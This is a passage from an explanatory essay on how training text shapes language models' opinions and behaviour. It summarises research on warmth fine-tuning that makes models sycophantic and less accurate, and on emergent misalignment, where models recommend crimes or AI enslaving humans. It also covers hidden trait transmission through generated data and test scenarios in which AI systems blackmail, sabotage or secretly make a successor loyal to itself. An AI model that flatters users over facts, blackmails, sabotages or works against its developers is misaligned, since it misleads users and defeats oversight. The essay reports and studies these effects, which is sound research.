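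If a fine-tuned model denied the claim about ability but still gave Julia the lower forecast, it would be one of Schwitzgebel's in-between cases of belief. The denial and the forecast would equally be part of the model's behaviour, and neither alone would settle what it believes.

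## What this means for training models on human text

A developer whose model still gives Julia the lower forecast has to decide what text to add, remove or rewrite. The three views of what models learn lead to different advice on that decision and on how to use the finished model.

| Decision | If models learn only usage | If they attribute opinions | If they endorse opinions |
|---|---|---|---|
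| Choosing example replies | Check the wording | Check what sort of person would write them | Check which opinions they imply |
| Removing an unwanted opinion | Delete the sentences that state it | Change which character the model writes as | Change what the text as a whole supports, then test the model's decisions |
| Interpreting what a model writes about itself | Ignore it | Treat it as part of a character | Compare it with the model's other behaviour |
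| Replacing survey respondents | Expect an echo of what people write | Use the model if its attributions are accurate | Check that its own opinions don't distort the answers |

### Teaching a character by example

Developers give an assistant its character largely by training it on examples of how that character talks. Anthropic's *Claude's Character* (2024) describes how the company did this for Claude 3. Staff wrote a list of traits in the first person, such as "I don't just say what I think [people] want to hear". For each trait, Claude then wrote relevant messages a user might send, wrote several replies in keeping with the trait, and ranked the replies by how well they fitted it. Anthropic used the rankings to train a preference model, which scores replies, and used that model to train Claude. No people rated the replies, but researchers checked how each trait changed Claude's behaviour.

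Anthropic preferred to train Claude to have broad traits rather than particular opinions. It also decided against training Claude to say it has no political or moral opinions. It argued that models pick up opinions throughout training, so a model that denied having any would seem more neutral than it was.

Training that aims only at tone can also change which claims a model accepts. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) had GPT-4o rewrite 3,667 chatbot replies from real conversations in a warmer style without changing the meaning or the facts. They fine-tuned five models, from Llama 3.1 8B to GPT-4o, on the rewritten replies and compared each with its original version. Error rates rose by 8.6 percentage points on medical questions, 8.4 on TruthfulQA, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and other disinformation, and 4.9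 on trivia.

The average gap between warm and original models was 7.4 points. It grew to 11.9 when the user mentioned feeling sad, and to 11 when the user stated a wrong answer. The Oxford Internet Institute's page on the study (2026) gives the example of the popular claim that coughing can stop a heart attack. Most models call the claim a hoax, but a warm model might begin by calling coughing "an interesting response".

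Fine-tuning itself didn't cause the extra errors. When the researchers trained three of the models on replies rewritten in a cold, concise style, error rates rose by at most 3 points and fell by as much as 13. The warm models also did about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, except for Llama 3.1 8B, which lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test. The researchers checked only 50 of the rewritten replies against the originals, so GPT-4o may have introduced mistakes they missed. But instructing three of the models to be warm, which involved no rewritten replies, also tended to reduce accuracy, though less consistently.

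Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that people who are being kind often avoid contradicting each other, so warm language and agreement go together in text. If so, the models learned how warm people handle awkward facts as well as how they word things. This doesn't show that the models came to believe the false claims, since someone comforting a sad friend may let a mistake pass without believing it. A better test would be to have a warm model write a first-aid manual, where there is nobody to comfort, and check whether it relies on the coughing claim.

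Even emotionally neutral examples can have side effects. Wu and colleagues found that two models trained on such replies were 33 and 23 points less likely to suggest that a distressed user seek help, apparently because the models had learned to talk like an ordinary person.

### Narrow training with wide effects

In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests. Each answer was code with a security flaw and no explanation. The trained model went on to write insecure code more than 80% of the time. It also gave harmful or hostile answers to 20% of selected questions unrelated to programming, compared with 0% for the original model. In some answers it recommended crimes, and in others it proposed that AI systems should enslave humans. The share of such answers was about 50%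 with GPT-4.1. Betley and colleagues call this effect emergent misalignment.

In one control experiment, the researchers kept the insecure code but changed the requests so that the user asked for it, for example to teach a class. Models trained on this version didn't become similarly misaligned. The researchers propose that the effect depends on the intention the examples suggest as well as their content, because someone who gives insecure code to an unsuspecting user probably means harm, while someone who supplies it on request is helping. The difference between the two versions is hard to explain if the models learned only to write a certain kind of code.

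Models probably learn to link flawed code with malice during pretraining. A Qwen model with no training beyond pretraining also gave misaligned answers after fine-tuning on insecure code. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) found that the effect varies between questions, and that a model's activations before the narrow fine-tuning can help predict how misaligned its answers will be afterwards.

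The training may also leave a model's internal representation of honesty largely intact. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) describes a version of Llama 3.3 70B fine-tuned on risky financial advice. The fine-tuning raised its rate of misaligned answers from 0% to 40.7% and lowered its score on an honesty test from 56.3% to 46.2%. The researchers then shifted its activations in a direction they had linked to honesty in the original model. Depending on the method, this raised the honesty score to 74.6% or 79.4% and roughly halved the rate of misaligned answers.

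Other negative text doesn't necessarily have this effect. Wu and colleagues trained models on beliefs such as "I am incapable", and those models gave misaligned answers to at most 0.1% of the same kind of questions.

Traits can even pass between models through text unrelated to those traits. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) took a "teacher" model that preferred owls and had it write sequences of numbers. A "student" model trained on those numbers came to prefer owls too. The version published in Nature, *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* (2026), reports that this happens even after researchers remove references to the trait.

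According to a Nature Asia press release, the mechanism is unclear and the traits tested were simple, such as a favourite animal. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes the effect to LoRA, the adapter-training method that Wu and colleagues also used. That paper concentrates on open models. Cloud and colleagues also found the effect reliably in models they fine-tuned through OpenAI's service, but OpenAI doesn't disclose the details of its method.

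Subliminal learning can pass on a trait through lists of numbers, which contain no opinions, so it provides little evidence about how models learn from common expressions. It matters to developers because they increasingly train models on text that other models wrote, and they wouldn't find a trait passed on this way by checking that text for unwanted opinions.

### Removing an unwanted opinion

A developer might try to remove the claim that knuckle-cracking causes arthritis by deleting every sentence that links the two. That would also delete explanations of why the claim is false, and it would miss a grandmother's warning that a boy who cracks his knuckles will be sorry when he is sixty. Wu and colleagues' results suggest that such remarks matter, because models still picked up a belief from sentences that barely hinted at it. A filter for openly prejudiced sentences would likewise miss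 the word associations that carry stereotypes.

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested filtering on the common opinion that AI systems deceive people and pursue their own goals. They trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch. For one, they used a list of blocked terms to remove text about AI and negative portrayals of other intelligent non-humans, which made up 9.3% of the pretraining text. They trained two others on unfiltered text plus synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, in which AI systems behaved either badly or well.

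The researchers then gave each model situations that an AI assistant might face and had it choose between two actions. In one situation, the assistant could secretly make its successor loyal to itself instead of to the developers. There were two sets of questions, and the synthetic documents covered the situations in only one of them. The table shows how often the models chose the misaligned action.

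| Training text | Situations covered by the documents | Other situations |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
| Text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

Filtering changed the models' later choices, but adding a small amount of text about well-behaved AI changed them much more. Doing both worked about as well as adding the text alone. The benefit lasted through further training. After identical fine-tuning, and with an instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on the added text chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the unfiltered model.

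After fine-tuning, the model trained on extra documents about badly behaved AI chose the misaligned action less often than the unfiltered model did. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier to target in later training. If so, removing all text about badly behaved AI could sometimes be a mistake.

These results fit the attribution view well. The researchers describe their questions as measuring how a model predicts an AI assistant will behave. A model that has learned what people say about AI systems, and then writes as one, will tend to behave the way people describe. Attributing an opinion can therefore directly affect a model's own behavior when the opinion is about the character it plays, unlike an opinion about knuckles.

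Developers can also change what a model infers during fine-tuning. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's attempts to stop Claude Sonnet 4 from choosing blackmail, sabotage or framing someone for a crime in fictional tests. Anthropic first trained the model on about 10,000 conversations in which the assistant resisted similar temptations, which reduced misaligned behaviour only from 22% to 15%. The rate fell to about 3% when the training replies made the same choice but more often discussed the ethical reasons for it.

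Training on text that didn't resemble the tests was similarly successful. Documents about Claude's constitution (Anthropic's statement of the character and values it wants Claude to have) and stories about admirable AI systems together cut the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%, even though the stories weren't specifically about blackmail.

The models that remembered the constitution's contents better also tended to give better answers to open questions and to blackmail less often, which suggests that they had learned more than how to recite it. These are a developer's tests of its own models, and Kutasov and colleagues warn that other companies may get different results.

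In Betley and colleagues' control experiment, the user's request for insecure code also changed what the model inferred, without removing any of the code. The notices that Slocum and colleagues put on false documents worked much less well, possibly because a notice leaves hundreds of words of confident assertion unchanged, while a request changes what it means to supply insecure code.

### What a model writes about itself

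Assistants often write "I'm happy to help". Support staff write the same thing in emails whatever their mood, so a model has plenty of opportunity to learn when the phrase is polite. It would be evidence of a state that functions like happiness only if the model wrote it more often when it was in that state:

odds after = odds before × p(phrase | state) / p(phrase | no state)

If the model wrote the phrase in 90% of replies with or without the state, the ratio would be 1 and the phrase would be no evidence of the state. If it wrote the phrase in 90% of replies with the state and 30% without it, seeing the phrase would triple the odds that the state was present. Nobody knows these figures for any model, but a phrase that appears in nearly every reply can't be strong evidence of the state.

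Denials of sentience have the same problem. In its account of Claude 3, Anthropic acknowledges that it had trained earlier models to say they weren't sentient or to avoid the subject. For Claude 3, it instead included a trait that described such questions as difficult and uncertain. A model's answer about its own sentience may therefore mainly reflect what its developer chose to train.

It can also be unclear whose opinion a model is reporting. After training on the constitution, models gave different answers to "what do you think" and "what does Claude think". Kutasov and colleagues found this difference even in Claude Opus 4.5, and interpreted it as a sign that the model hasn't fully taken on the Claude character.

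Stronger evidence would come from choices that don't involve the phrase "I'm happy to help". If a model has a state that functions like enjoying helpful work, it should choose that work over an equally easy alternative when nobody has asked about its feelings. It should make the same choice in another language and when it writes as another character. Researchers could also look for an activation pattern that accompanies the phrase and change it. If the model's choice of tasks changed too, the phrase would be connected to something that guides its behaviour. If only the wording changed, the phrase would probably be a polite formula. None of these tests would show whether the model experiences anything.

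### Models in place of survey respondents

A researcher who uses a model in place of survey respondents needs it to attribute opinions accurately, whether or not it shares them. If the survey asks how many parents think that cracking knuckles causes arthritis, it doesn't matter that the model rejects the claim. A model's own view can even make its attributions less accurate, as happened when models checked the facts and then denied that a user held a false belief.

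There is some evidence that models can predict people's behaviour. Wu and colleagues cite a 2025 Nature paper by Binz and colleagues, in which a language model fine-tuned on behavioural data predicted human choices across many experiments. That supports using models to predict choices in similar experiments, but opinion surveys measure something different, and most users wouldn't fine-tune a model first.

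When Li, Shirado and Das used GPT-4o to simulate people, it got the direction of well-established group differences right, but it sometimes had nearly everyone in a group make the same choice. A researcher who relied on its figures would misjudge how much people within each group disagree.

This can happen even when a model can state the right percentage. Suppose 60% of parents believe the knuckle claim and a model writes every simulated parent as a typical one. All the simulated parents will say yes, and the survey will overstate the share who believe it by 40 points. Asking the model directly for the percentage avoids this mistake, but its estimate still needs checking against a survey of real people. That check is impossible for questions nobody has asked real people yet.

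### How far the results apply

Most of these findings come from small open models, concentrated training or both. Tice and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on documents that included an average of about 2,800 examples of good behaviour for each situation covered. Every answer in Betley and colleagues' main training set contained insecure code. Ordinary text is rarely so consistent, and Wu and colleagues found that mixing in remarks expressing other beliefs weakens the effect.

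These effects aren't always stronger in small models, though. Emergent misalignment was nearly absent in weaker models and most common in GPT-4.1, so an experiment on a small model could miss it. Warmth training reduced accuracy in all five models tested, including GPT-4o. But GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 are both more than a year old, and the results may not carry over to newer models or to more elaborate training.

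Ibrahim and colleagues also point out that their tests may overstate the risk, because people may seldom combine a personal disclosure, an emotional cue and a factual question in one message. But they trained their models on general conversations, and the more intimate ones that companion apps may use could have a larger effect.
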